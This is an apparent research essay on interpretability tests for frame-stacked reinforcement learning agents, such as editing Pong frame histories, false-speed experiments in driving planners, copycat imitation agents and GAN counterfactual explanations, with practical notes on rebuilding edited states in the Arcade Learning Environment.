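The kill experiment has a simple counterpart in Pong. The tester keeps the newest frame, with the ball at 39, and changes the ball's positions in the older frames from 30, 33 and 36 to 48, 45 and 42. The ball is in the same place but now arrives from the other side. If the agent's output does not change, the agent isn't using the ball's direction in that situation.

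Most published tests use the cruder method of rearranging or removing whole frames, which is easier because it doesn't require finding the ball. The table shows how these operations affect the example ball and its fitted speed.

| Operation | Positions, oldest to newest | Fitted speed | Apparent motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 33, 36, 39 | 3 | steady |
| Opposite history | 48, 45, 42, 39 | −3 | steady, the other way |
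| Reverse all four frames | 39, 36, 33, 30 | −3 | steady, but the newest position differs |
| Reverse the three older frames | 36, 33, 30, 39 | 0.6 | backward, then a jump of 9 |
| Copy the newest frame | 39, 39, 39, 39 | 0 | none |
| Blank the three older frames | none, none, none, 39 | undefined | the ball appears from nowhere |

Shuffling the older frames is a weaker test than it sounds. Three frames have six possible orders, and for this ball the fitted speed stays between 0.6 and 3 in all of them, so the ball never seems to go backward. A network that estimates speed roughly could give almost the same output for a shuffled stack, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the network ignores motion.

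These operations also affect everything on the screen at once. If a Pong agent reacts to reversed frames, it uses some kind of motion, but that could be the motion of the ball, the opponent's paddle or its own paddle. To tell whether the agent is responding to the ball or the opponent's paddle, the tester still has to edit one object at a time.

No published figures seem to exist for reversing, freezing or shuffling the frames of a standard Atari agent, though there are figures for other systems. *Temporal Preservation over Processing* (2026), a study of networks that detect objects in video, describes several such tests and what to expect from each. One replaces the last frame with a neutral average value, and a severe drop in accuracy points to heavy reliance on that frame. Another does the same to every frame except the last, which shows how well the network can do without any history.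 A third shuffles every frame except the last, and if accuracy stays high, the network relies mainly on the last frame.

*Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) shuffled five-frame inputs to vision-language models for driving. After extra training, the models answered a question about future speed correctly 72.4% of the time with the frames in order and 72.2% with them shuffled, so they had learned to answer it while hardly using frame order. On another task, the extra training raised the gap between ordered and shuffled frames from 0.8 to 3.1 points. An agent that must act on a speed, rather than answer questions about it, may learn to use frame order more.

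Whether order matters can also depend on the situation. *MOON* (2026) studies agents that follow written directions through buildings and keep a history of frames and actions. While the agents were on the right route, shuffling the history lowered their success by 5 to 11 points, and replacing it with one from another scene lowered it by 6 to 20. At 779 points some time after an agent had left the route, the success deficit was 13.2 points with the true history, 13.0 with a shuffled one and 12.5 with one from another scene. Filling the history with copies of the current frame or with noise still left deficits of 8.7 and 7.7. Once these agents had gone wrong, having a long history seems to have caused much of the deficit, whatever the history contained. A tester who uses only successful stretches of play could miss this difference.

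*SimpleMemVLA* (2026) ran more selective tests on a robot policy that receives past video. In one task, the robot had to remember which cover hid a red block. When the researchers masked the frames that showed the block being covered, the robot chose the wrong cover. When they masked other frames, its choice stayed the same. In another task, they replaced a demonstration that began with a forward move with one that began with a move to the right, and the robot moved right. Substituting a different demonstration that also began with a forward move changed nothing. These control edits make the result convincing because they show that the robot was responding to the content of the frames and not just to their being altered.

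An agent's choice of action may also be too coarse to register a small effect. *Temporal Forcing* (2026) uses a finer measure for robot policies. Its researchers replaced past frames one slot at a time and computed

r = ‖A′ − A‖ / ‖A‖

where A is the planned sequence of movements with the original frames and A′ the sequence with the replacement. A Pong tester could compute the same ratio from the network's action values or probabilities, separately for each of the four frames. This would show which frame matters most even when the paddle ends up doing the same thing.

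### False speeds in driving

The clearest experiments on false speed come from self-driving research, where the network often receives speed as a separate number that researchers can change without altering the camera images. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on VAD, a network that plans a car's path for the next three seconds. It measured the average distance between the planned path and the one a human driver had taken.

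With correct inputs, the average error was 0.37 metres. Blanking every camera image raised it only to 0.46 metres, although the network's scores for detecting objects and road lines fell to zero. Setting the speed to zero while leaving the images intact raised the error to 6.16 metres, and the planned path barely left the starting point. When the images and the speed reading disagreed, the network followed the speed reading.

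Li and colleagues trace this to the training data. The car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of it, so continuing at the current speed is nearly always a good plan. A small network given only the car's own motion and a driving command, with no camera input, reached an error of 0.35 metres.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, repeated the test on their own version of VAD and on AdaptiveAD, a network they designed to depend less on the speed reading. They also ran both in Bench2Drive, a simulator in which the car drives along the path it has planned. The table gives the average errors in metres and the driving scores (higher is better).

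| Speed reading | VAD, first study | VAD, second study | AdaptiveAD | VAD, driving score | AdaptiveAD, driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 44.35 | 49.47 |
| Zero | 6.16 | 5.54 | 4.08 | 14.63 | 19.91 |
| Half | 3.19 | 3.05 | 2.41 | 41.22 | 45.81 |
| One and a half times | 3.20 | 3.22 | 2.74 | 22.78 | 29.88 |
| 100 metres per second | 208 | 14.93 | 5.06 | 6.14 | 9.42 |

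The first column is close to what plain extrapolation would give. If a planner multiplies the speed reading by time, its error is proportional to the error in the reading. A speed that is 50% too low or too high should therefore cause about half the error of a speed of zero, and 3.19 and 3.20 are about half of 6.16.

At 100 metres per second, far above any speed in city traffic, the error is 208 metres in the first version of VAD and 15 metres in the second, although the two reacted almost identically to the milder changes. A likely reason is that the first version feeds the speed directly into the part that plans the path, while Tang and colleagues say theirs feeds it in earlier, where the network builds its overhead view of the scene. A tester working with Pong therefore can't predict the reaction to an impossible 23-pixel step from the reaction to a step of 4 or 5 pixels.

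The measured effect of a false speed also depends on the score used. In the planning test, speeds that were too low and too high did equal harm. In the simulator, halving the speed lowered VAD's score by only three points, while raising it by half lowered it by more than twenty. A false speed of zero looks like an improvement if the only measure is the share of planned paths that hit a kerb, which fell from 2.47% to 1.23% because a stationary car does not hit kerbs.

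These experiments show what a network may do with a wrong speed. But a Pong agent has to work out the speed from its frames, and the experiments don't show that a network would get a wrong speed from a mixed stack.

### Agents that copy their previous action

A history of frames shows the motion of other objects and also what the agent has just done, because the agent's actions move its paddle. This can cause problems in imitation learning, where a network learns to reproduce an expert's recorded actions instead of learning from rewards.

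In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) use the example of a car at a red light to explain the problem. The expert brakes for many steps, then accelerates when the light turns green. A network that always repeats the expert's previous action is right at every step except the one where the light changes. Training pushes the network toward this shortcut because it can infer the previous action from the last two frames, but on the road it would keep braking and never set off. Wen and colleagues expect such copying when successive expert actions are very similar and the history reveals the earlier ones.

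They tested this on six simulated robots, giving the networks two successive sets of joint positions but no velocities. To detect copying, they measured how well the previous nine actions predicted each action. On all six robots, the imitators' actions were easier to predict than the expert's. A two-legged walker fell because one knee kept repeating its last movement. Some imitators on the Half-Cheetah, a running robot, never started moving.

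An agent of this kind can get stuck when its recent frames show no motion. If nothing moved between the last two frames, the previous action was probably to stay still, and in the demonstrations an expert who was standing still usually stood still for another step. The network therefore keeps the agent still, and the next pair of frames is motionless again. The same could happen at the start of an Atari episode, when the software fills the stack with copies of the first frame, or when a tester freezes the older frames. The tester's edit could still affect the agent after the last mixed stack has passed, because the edit made the agent stop and the genuine frames therefore show a paddle that has not moved. The ball does keep moving in those frames, so an agent that attends to it can recover.

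A network can predict an expert's actions well on recorded data and still be copying the previous action. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, Wen and colleagues trained a second network with a penalty for retaining information about the previous action that does not help predict the next one. Its mean squared error in predicting the expert's actions was about ten times that of the copying network, 0.0095 against 0.0009. But when the networks controlled the robot, its reward was 683 and the copying network's was 293. In Half-Cheetah, removing the history altogether made performance worse. Networks given only the current positions averaged a reward of −38, compared with 820 for networks with a history and 1,250 for networks with a history and the full anti-copying method. The expert averaged 1,336.

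Chang and Gupta (2023), in *One-shot Visual Imitation via Attributed Waypoints and Demonstration Augmentation*, found a related preference in a robot arm meant to imitate a video demonstration. The policy received the demonstration and its own last six frames. On its own, it reached the correct object in 12% of trials. When a perfect controller took one step toward that object for it, the rate rose to 58%, even though reaching the object took about 12 steps. One step toward a wrong object raised the rate of reaching wrong objects from 27% to 50%. The demonstration stayed the same, so the policy seems to have relied more on its recent movements. However, the extra step also changed the arm's actual position, which may explain part of the effect.

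Robots still got stuck in 2026, but the explanations differ. In *STEP*, Li, Cong and colleagues (2026) describe an "execution deadlock" in a real robot arm whose successive commands barely varied. They attribute it to friction and dead zones in the motors, where a small command produces no movement, rather than to the history. Their software compares successive sequences of commands and adds random noise when the difference falls below a threshold, which cut the average duration of a task by 59%. This improvement doesn't establish what caused the deadlock. Their method starts each new sequence from a prediction based on the previous one, so copying could contribute to the standstill, and random noise would free the robot in either case. A better test would be to show a frozen history to a robot that is free to move and check whether it stops.

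The navigation agents in *MOON* had a milder form of the same tendency. When they had just stepped forward and begun to leave the route, agents that still had their history continued forward in 48.1% of cases. The expert continued forward less often, and so did the same agents after the researchers cleared their history.

Agents trained on rewards have less reason to copy earlier actions, because they lose points when they repeat an outdated one. The Pong agents in the earlier experiments learned from rewards. If a tester studies an agent that learned from recorded games instead, its paddle may stop after an edit for reasons unrelated to the ball or the opponent.

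### Four reactions to a false jump

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that makes one object jump in an Atari agent's frame stack and then identifies how the agent reacts. Work on other systems suggests that the agent may ignore the jump, infer a high speed from it, behave erratically, or treat it as a familiar event such as the start of a new point. In many cases all four reactions could move the paddle in the same direction, so the tester needs further comparisons to tell them apart.

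The edited stack 30, 33, 36, 59 can be compared with two other stacks that have the ball at 59 in the newest frame. In the first, the ball is at 50, 53, 56 and 59, so it moves at its normal speed of 3. In the second, it is at 32, 41, 50 and 59, so it moves at a steady speed of 9, which is the fitted speed of the edited stack. The second stack is a fair comparison only if the ball can reach that speed in the real game. The tester should compare action values or probabilities rather than just the chosen actions, since Pong offers few distinct movements.

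| Reaction | Output for the edited stack | What happens as the jump grows |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the jump | the same as for the ball at normal speed | nothing, if the newest frame stays the same |
| Extrapolates it | close to that for a steadily fast ball | the change grows with the implied speed |
| Behaves erratically | matches neither | no regular pattern |
| Treats it as a known event | similar to that after a real event of the kind | a sudden switch, then little further change |

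**Ignoring the jump.** The tester can vary the jump without moving the ball in the newest frame by shifting the older positions, for example to 20, 23 and 26. If the output stays the same, the agent is using only the new position, and the edit does what the tester intended. A network might also discount the newest frame as an outlier, in which case the output would match that for the unedited stack 30, 33, 36, 39. This looks as if the ball has no effect on the agent, when the agent is still following the ball in the older frames.

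**Extrapolating the jump** is the best-supported reaction, thanks to the driving experiments. A jump in the opposite direction should shift the output the other way. The tester should check whether the paddle heads for the point where a ball with the implied velocity would arrive, allowing for bounces when the jump is vertical.

**Erratic behaviour.** Instability is better evidence of erratic behaviour than a surprising action, since extrapolation can also send the paddle away from the ball. The tester can move the ball by one more pixel in all four frames, which hardly changes the situation, and check whether the action flips. The tester can also train several agents in the same way. If they agree on ordinary stacks but disagree on the edited one, their training probably never determined how to handle it. The score alone can show that an agent failed but not what kind of failure it was,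 as when Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent lost most of its reward after a small change to the starting position.

To test whether an agent takes an edit for an event it knows, the tester needs recordings of how the agent responds to the real event. In Pong, these would cover the first few steps after the ball returns to the centre. The tester can then make the ball jump to the centre in one trial and equally far to some other place in another. An agent that takes the jump to the centre for a new point should react more strongly to it than to the other jump, and its paddle should move as it does in the recordings. This reaction is plausible because the robot in *SimpleMemVLA* acted on inserted footage as if the events in it had really happened.

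An agent may also react differently to small and large jumps, as the two versions of VAD did with false speeds. The tester should therefore try a range of jump sizes, starting below the largest step the ball takes in ordinary games.

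## Choosing which frames of a stack to edit

A tester who can access the agent's stored frames can edit the older ones too. Suppose again that the ball is really at 39 and the tester wants to show it at 59. The four main ways to build such a stack all put the ball at 59 in the newest frame, but they differ in the older frames.

| Edit | Ball positions, oldest to newest | Fitted speed | Keeps | Breaks |
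|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest frame only | 30, 33, 36, 59 | 9 | the three older frames | the ball's path |
| Four copies of the edited frame | 59, 59, 59, 59 | 0 | agreement between frames | the motion of every object |
| Same shift in all four frames | 50, 53, 56, 59 | 3 | the ball's speed and direction | its relation to walls, paddles and bricks |
| A separate position in each frame | for example 65, 63, 61, 59 | −2 here | a smooth path at a speed the tester chooses | the link to the real ball's motion |

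Editing only the newest frame takes the least work, because the tester can change each frame as it arrives without changing the frames the agent has stored. It suits an agent that receives one frame at a time, or one that ignored its older frames in earlier tests. It also suits questions about jumps, such as how a robot would react to a camera fault that lasts one frame. It is a poor choice for the Pong question because it creates a false jump.

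If the stack is four copies of the edited frame, the ball doesn't jump between frames, but nothing else moves either, including the opponent's paddle. The tester can still make a fair comparison by also giving the agent four copies of the original frame, so that the two stacks differ only in where the ball is. But the result applies to a motionless game, which a Pong agent rarely encounters after the start of an episode. This edit is better suited to questions about things that never move, such as the walls of a maze.

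How much information a frozen stack leaves out depends on the game. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025), which trains agents using a learned model of the game, removed frame stacking in five Atari games. Performance fell in all five, and the agents failed completely in Boxing and Breakout. It fell only a little in Kung Fu Master, possibly because enemies there face the way they are walking, so a single frame shows their direction. These agents trained without older frames, which differs from freezing the frames of an agent that trained with them. Even so, a frozen ball in Breakout or Pong should matter more than a frozen enemy in Kung Fu Master.

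The tester must also decide what the agent receives at the next decision. If the copies stay in the store and the drawn ball then moves at its normal speed, the next two stacks show the ball at 59, 59, 59, 62 and 59, 59, 62, 65, so it seems to start from rest. If the tester makes four fresh copies for every decision, the ball's position changes between decisions but not within a stack.

Shifting the ball by the same amount in all four frames is the best default for the Pong question. The tester cuts the ball out of each frame and pastes it 20 pixels further on in the same frame, so each copy keeps the slight stretch that matches its speed. If the tester also shifts the ball in every later frame, no stack mixes shifted and unshifted frames. The shift changes only the ball's position relative to everything else, which is what the tester wants to study.

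The tester has to set a separate position in each frame when the question is about speed or direction, or when a plain shift would produce an impossible path. This takes the most work, because the tester has to calculate four positions, draw the ball with the right amount of stretch, and, in a game like Kung Fu Master, turn an enemy around if it should walk the other way.

### Where a single shift fails

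A shift moves one object but not the things it might touch. The next table shows two cases where this goes wrong. It gives the ball's height as it moves 3 pixels per step, with the upper wall at 83 as before.

| Situation | Real heights | After the shift | Problem | A possible path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball near the wall, shifted up 20 | 60, 63, 66, 69 | 80, 83, 86, 89 | the last two are beyond the wall | 80, 83, 80, 77 |
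| Ball just after a bounce, shifted down 20 | 79, 82, 81, 78 | 59, 62, 61, 58 | the ball turns around in open space | 67, 64, 61, 58 |

In the first case, holding the ball at the wall, at 80, 83, 83 and 83, makes it appear to stop abruptly. Letting it bounce gives a possible path, but one that ends at 77, which is 8 pixels above the real ball instead of 20. No edit can put this ball 20 pixels higher, because the wall is only 14 pixels away. The tester could shift the ball down instead.

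In the second case, only the older two positions need to change, so that the ball comes down in a straight line instead of reversing direction 20 pixels below the wall. A tester who looked only at the newest two frames would not see the mistake.

Contact with another object is harder to repair. If the ball has just bounced off the opponent's paddle and the tester shifts it up by 20 pixels in all four frames, the ball reverses its horizontal direction in empty space, well above the paddle. Shifting the paddle too would make the bounce possible again, but it would also realign the ball with the opponent, which defeats the purpose of the test. In Breakout, a ball shifted into a brick should break the brick, turn around and raise the score, so the tester would have to edit in those changes too.

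The simplest remedy is to use only stacks in which neither the real ball nor the drawn one touches anything. This need not rule out many stacks. If the ball is rising at 3 pixels per step, a stack without a wall bounce can start at any height from 0 to 74. If the drawn ball is shifted up by 20 pixels, the real ball must start at 54 or lower to keep the drawn one below the wall, which leaves 55 of the 75 starting heights. For the remaining cases, the tester can calculate each position separately or get the positions by replaying the game from an earlier state.

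### One crop for the whole stack

The same problem arises in data augmentation, where researchers alter an agent's training pictures at random so that it learns to cope with variation. In *CURL*, Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020) cut a random square of 84 by 84 pixels out of a picture of 100 by 100. They chose new coordinates for each stack but used the same ones for every frame within it, to keep the information about motion.

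The square can start at any of 17 positions both horizontally and vertically. If each frame had its own random crop, the whole picture could shift by up to 16 pixels along each axis from one frame to the next, with a standard deviation of about 7. A ball moving 3 pixels per step would still appear to move 3 pixels if the whole stack shared one crop, but with separate crops it could appear to move anywhere from 13 pixels backward to 19 forward.

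Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (RAD), applied the same rule to ten kinds of alteration, including rotation, colour changes and small patches that hide part of the picture. For algorithms such as PPO, which learn from recent play, they also kept the alteration the same from one time step to the next. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation During Deployment*, also cropped all the frames in a stack the same way, using stacks of three.

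The argument for this rule is sound, but it is unclear how much worse an agent would perform if researchers broke it. Neither CURL nor RAD seems to compare the rule with cropping each frame separately, and no later study seems to have measured the difference.

A consistent crop is also safer than a consistent shift of one object. The crop moves the walls and paddles together with the ball, so a ball that bounced off a wall in the original still does. An agent trained on such crops has practiced with whole scenes that are slightly out of place, but has had no extra practice with a ball far from the opponent's paddle, so a tester can't assume the training makes it robust to the Pong edit.

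### Two systems that generate a single frame

Some researchers let a neural network decide what to edit. They aim for a counterfactual explanation, here a slightly changed picture that would have led the agent to choose a different action. The two best-known systems for Atari agents both generate one frame, although the agents receive four.

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on stacks of four grey frames. Each action lasted eight raw frames, or seven in Space Invaders, so the newest and oldest frames in a stack were up to 0.4 seconds apart, twice the gap in the standard set-up. The generator received only the current frame, in colour.

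The agent's network condenses all four frames into a list of 256 numbers, from which it computes its action probabilities. A second network compresses this list to 128 numbers, and the software adjusts them until they favour the desired action while staying close to the original. The adjusted numbers give new action probabilities, which the generator uses to draw a frame, along with a short description of the current frame. Training has removed information about the action from this description.

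The adjusted numbers come from four frames and may well encode motion, but the output is a still picture. If changing a bullet's direction would change the agent's action, the generator can show that only as a change in position or appearance. A viewer might then conclude that the bullet's position matters, when the agent was responding to its direction.

Olson and colleagues judged their pictures by showing them to people. They decided against using the agent's probability of choosing the new action as a measure, because it can be high for pictures that are obviously fake and for changes too small to notice. In one study, 30 people tried to tell which of two Space Invaders agents could not see its own ship. Of these, 57% were right after watching videos of both agents, and 90% were right after seeing the generated pictures.

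A still picture can help show which objects an agent uses, but it gives little information about motion. In Olson and colleagues' study, participants could click on the original picture to play its four frames, but the changed picture had no earlier frames to play. Olson and colleagues also warn that their generator sometimes loses small objects such as shots, and that this could matter in Pong, where the ball is the smallest object.

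Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) simplified the approach in *GANterfactual-RL*. They recorded a trained agent's play and grouped the frames by the action the agent chose. They then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to turn a frame from one group into a similar frame from another. A GAN has a generator, which produces pictures, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. In this GAN, the discriminator also learned to predict the agent's action from a frame.

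They saved only the newest of the four frames, reasoning that it generally influences the agent's decision most. They also wanted the results to look like the colour frames people see when they play. To test a generated frame on the agent, they stacked it four times, then applied the usual preprocessing.

Such and colleagues' comparison of filter weights supports the claim about the newest frame, at least for several common algorithms. This justifies editing the newest frame but not replacing the others. Using four copies of the generated picture changes the older frames too, even if the generator has changed nothing. The paper's measures of edit size do not include this change because they compare one original picture with one generated picture.

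Training and testing also differ. Each frame is labelled with the action the agent chose when it received a moving stack, so the GAN learns which frames go with "move left" in ordinary play. The test, however, checks what the agent does when the same frame is repeated to fill the stack. Two moving stacks can end in the same frame and lead to different actions, so the newest frame may not determine the right label. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, criticise the repeated frame because it "risks misleading labels", especially when training the discriminator.

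### What a success rate on motionless input means

Huber and colleagues measured validity, the share of generated frames for which the agent chooses the intended action. They tested three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards and the two Space Invaders agents from the 2021 study. The last column of the table is one divided by the number of actions.

| Agent | Actions | GANterfactual-RL | Earlier method | Equal share |
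|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, standard rewards | 5 | 59% | 28% | 20% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 5 | 49% | 20% | 20% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for avoiding ghosts | 5 | 46% | 20% | 20% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 6 | 70% | 18% | 17% |
| Space Invaders, cannot see its ship | 6 | 53% | 17% | 17% |

Every input in this test was motionless, so a success may be due to either the changed picture or the frozen game. Suppose an agent moves right in ordinary play but stops when all four frames are the same. A generated picture meant to make it stop then counts as a success even if the generator has added only a little noise. Freezing can also hide a real effect if the picture would have changed the action in a moving game.

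We can work out how much freezing alone could contribute by considering a generator that always returns the original frame unchanged. According to the instructions for the published code, hcmlab's *GANterfactual-RL*, the evaluation makes one picture for each possible target action on every test frame. An agent that always picks its top-rated action would respond to four copies of the original frame in the same way whatever the target, so at most one target per frame could count as a success. If the targets include the action the agent originally chose, this generator scores 20% with five actions and 17% with six. If they don't, it scores at most 25% and 20%.

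GANterfactual-RL's rates of 46% to 70% are far above these limits, so its pictures do influence the agents' actions in motionless stacks, and freezing cannot be the whole explanation. For four of the five agents, however, the earlier method scores about the same as a generator whose pictures had no effect. Huber and colleagues suggest that that method's training did too little to ensure that the final picture produces the right action. The frozen test may also lower its scores, since Olson's team made the pictures for people to look at.

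The missing control is the unedited original frame, stacked four times. It would show how often freezing alone changes the agent's action, and to which action. Suppose there are 1,000 test frames with four alternative actions each, making 4,000 generated pictures. If freezing alone changes the action in 300 frames, each new action matches one of that frame's four targets, so the unedited frames would already count as successes in 300 of 4,000 cases, or 7.5%. The tester could then remove these cases and compute the success rate from the rest.

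Neither the paper nor the instructions for its code mention this control. The code published with *SAFE-RL* includes versions of both methods, so other researchers could use it to run the control. This would only separate the effect of the picture from the effect of freezing. To find out whether the same change works in a moving game, they would also have to make the change in four frames that show normal motion.

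### Generating all four frames

Samadi and colleagues built a system that generates the whole stack. For each decision, they recorded the last four grey frames, plus the current one in colour for people to look at, and their generator produces new versions of all five. The discriminator compares generated stacks with real ones, so in principle it can learn to reject stacks in which the ball jumps between frames.

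They tested the system on Pong and other games and compared it with their own versions of the two earlier methods. The table shows validity for agents trained with three algorithms. A2C, like PPO, learns action probabilities directly.

| Pong agent | Olson and colleagues' method | GANterfactual-RL | SAFE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 92% | 66% | 94% |
| PPO | 71% | 85% | almost 100% |
| A2C | 96% | 68% | 100% |

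This improvement can't be credited to the four frames alone. SAFE-RL also trains its generator directly on the output of the agent under study, which GANterfactual-RL does not, and uses an importance map to confine the changes to pixels that affect the agent. When Samadi and colleagues switched off the two parts of the training that depend on this map, validity for a DQN agent in a highway driving game fell from 100% to 77%, close to the 74% that GANterfactual-RL had reached. If the reduced version still generated four frames, as it seems to have done, generating four frames made little difference in that game.

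Success rates also vary widely between studies. In Pac-Man and Space Invaders, Olson's method reached 71% to 100% in these tests, compared with 17% to 28% in the tests by Huber and colleagues. The agents and settings differed. Samadi and colleagues also report that the method often produced the same scene repeatedly in these two games. A picture that reliably triggers an action scores well on validity even if it has little to do with the original situation.

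The measures in the SAFE-RL study cover the number and size of the pixel changes, the realism of the pictures, and the agent's action, but none of them checks motion. In one Pong example, the system draws a new ball closer to the agent's paddle, and the agent switches from moving down to moving up. A tester should find the ball in all four generated frames and calculate its implied velocity before concluding that the agent reacted to the ball's position. A discriminator makes impossible motion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

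No method from 2025 or 2026 seems to edit one object throughout a frame stack. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only five methods that produce counterfactual states, including the three GAN-based methods described here. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for better actions instead of changing the pictures. *Look Back* (2026) also changes the action, then uses a learned video model to generate what would have followed in Chrome's dinosaur game.

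*STACHE* (2025) changes the features that describe a state, one small step at a time, until the agent's action changes. It does not require the resulting state to be one the game can reach. This can be useful, because the Pong test needs a situation that the game almost never produces. But with an agent that receives the ball's current and previous positions as a list, it could change only one of them, which would create a false speed.

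*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes the opposite approach, RACCER, which searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the original state to one in which the agent would act differently. It favours short sequences that the agent would be likely to choose. The game produces every frame along the way, so the frames should be consistent with one another. In Pong, however, the opponent follows the ball whatever the agent does, so this search would rarely find a state in which the opponent is far from the ball.

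## Rebuilding an edited history in the simulator

A tester who can change the game's variables can separate the ball from the opponent without waiting for it to happen in ordinary play. They can go back to a few steps before the decision they want to study, move the ball at that point, and let the game run forward again. The game then draws every frame in the stack, so the ball has the right amount of stretch and bounces off walls where it should.

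Most Atari research uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that lets a program control the emulator. ALE can save a game in progress and restore it later. It has also been able to overwrite the console's memory since version 0.7.0, released in 2021, according to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes*.

Suppose again that the ball is really at 39 and the tester wants to show it at 59, moving right at its usual 3 pixels per step. The procedure has six steps.

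1. Restore the game as it was four time steps before the decision, when the ball was at 27. The test program must have saved the game at that point.
2. Change the ball's position in memory so that it is at 47, and leave its speed alone.
3. Run the game forward four time steps, with an action for each.
4. Process the frames exactly as in training and keep the four observations. They show the ball at 50, 53, 56 and 59.
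5. Replace everything in the agent's frame stack with these four observations, oldest first.
6. Give the stack to the network and record its action values or probabilities.

The tester should then repeat the procedure from the same save without moving the ball. This should reproduce the original stack pixel for pixel, with the ball at 30, 33, 36 and 39. If it doesn't, something besides the edit has changed, and the edited stack is probably wrong too.

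These positions are in pixels of the small grey picture, while the console's memory uses the game's own units. If the software shrinks the whole screen to 84 by 84, a shift of 20 pixels is about 38 raw pixels horizontally or 50 vertically. The tester can change the memory value by that much and check on the screen that the ball moved the right distance.

### Finding the right starting position

If a ball is at x, moves at v pixels per step and hits nothing, then m steps earlier it was at x − mv. For example, a ball now at 59 and moving at 3 pixels per step was at 50 three steps earlier, which is its position in the oldest frame of the stack. The procedure goes back one more step, to 47, because the oldest observation merges two raw frames. If the tester placed the ball at 50 three steps before the decision, both raw frames would have been captured before the edit and would show the ball in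 its old place.

A wall can rule out a straight path. Suppose the tester wants the ball at height 5, rising at 3 pixels per step, with the lower wall at 0. The formula puts it at −4 three steps earlier, beyond the wall. The ball can still reach 5 if it starts at 4, moves down and bounces, in which case the four frames show it at 4, 1, 2 and 5. To set this up, the tester has to reverse the ball's vertical velocity in memory as well as change its position.

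Sometimes there is no solution. Suppose an unbroken wall of bricks in Breakout fills the heights from 52 to 57, and the tester wants the ball just above it, at 59 and rising at 3. Three steps earlier the ball would have been at 50, below the bricks. If the tester starts it there, it bounces off the bricks at 52, and the next three observations show it at 51, 48 and 45. An earlier start doesn't help, because the ball can't pass the bricks without breaking one. A tester who painted the ball into the frames at 50, 53, 56 and 59 could easily miss this, but running the simulator makes it obvious. The tester could instead start the ball above the bricks and let it fall, which would give a smooth stack, but the ball could not have got there.

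The Pong test is difficult for a different reason: after a simulator edit, the opponent chases the moved ball. Suppose the tester puts the ball 20 pixels above the opponent, the ball flies level, and the opponent's paddle can move 2 pixels per step. When the agent decides four steps later, the gap has shrunk to 12 pixels. To leave a gap of 20 at the decision, the tester can start with a gap of 28. The stack then shows the opponent moving toward a distant ball, as the game would draw it.

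Alternatively, the tester can hold the opponent in place by overwriting its position at every step. This keeps the gap but breaks the rule that the opponent follows the ball. The tester also has to find the right memory cell. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) report in *HackAtari*, a collection of Atari games altered through their memory, that Pong keeps the opponent's position in two cells, 21 and 50. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but changing cell 50 has no effect because the game does not use the new value and overwrites it at the next step.

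### Old frames in the stacking wrapper

The most common mistake in this procedure is to edit the game correctly but forget the frame stack. In most setups, the stack is stored in a wrapper, a layer of software between the game and the agent. In the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium wrapper, the stored frames change only when the environment takes a step or resets, so restoring a saved game or overwriting the game's memory does not update them.

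The table shows what the wrapper delivers when the tester restores the game from three steps before the decision, moves the ball to 50 and runs three steps. This procedure seems right from the formula.

| Steps since the restore | Ball positions in the stack | Fitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30, 33, 36, 39 | 3 |
| 1 | 33, 36, 39, 53 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 36, 39, 53, 56 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 39, 53, 56, 59 | 6.3 |
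| 4 | 53, 56, 59, 62 | 3 |

After three steps the ball is at 59, as planned, and its last two movements are correct. But the oldest frame in the stack still comes from the game before the restore, so the ball seems to jump 14 pixels, and its fitted speed is more than twice the true speed. The stack is mixed even though the simulator edit was correct. Running as many steps as the stack has frames replaces every old frame, which is another reason to start four steps back.

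Resetting the environment doesn't solve the problem. A reset after the restore starts a new game and discards the edit, while a reset before it leaves four copies of the opening screen in the stack. Stable-Baselines3, another widely used library, also changes the stack when the environment takes a step (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_frame_stack*). On a reset, it sets the stack to zeros before adding the first frame, so the old contents left in the stack would be mostly blank.

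A tester can also write the four new observations into the stack by hand. If the agent will keep playing afterward, the tester must write them to the wrapper's stored frames, not just to the copy that Gymnasium returns at each step.

Old frames can also survive outside the stack. The Farama Foundation's preprocessing wrapper keeps a separate buffer for the two raw frames it merges, along with its own count of the player's lives. A full step replaces both frames in the buffer, but a step can stop early if the wrapper is set to end an episode after each lost life. Suppose the wrapper last counted five lives in Breakout and the tester restores a save with three. The wrapper treats the difference as a lost life and stops after one raw frame, before it has refilled the buffer, so it returns an observation from the abandoned game.

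Faster software can make the stack harder to access. ALE's vector environment, which runs many games in parallel, skips and stacks frames in its own compiled code. Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* lists no function for saving, restoring or refilling the stack. Running one game at a time with the ordinary wrappers is easier for this kind of test, provided they process frames the same way.

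### What a saved game leaves out

A restored game may not repeat itself exactly, even though the console is deterministic, because many set-ups repeat actions at random or vary the frame skip. Farama Foundation's *Atari*, a guide to these games in Gymnasium, calls the random repeats "sticky actions".

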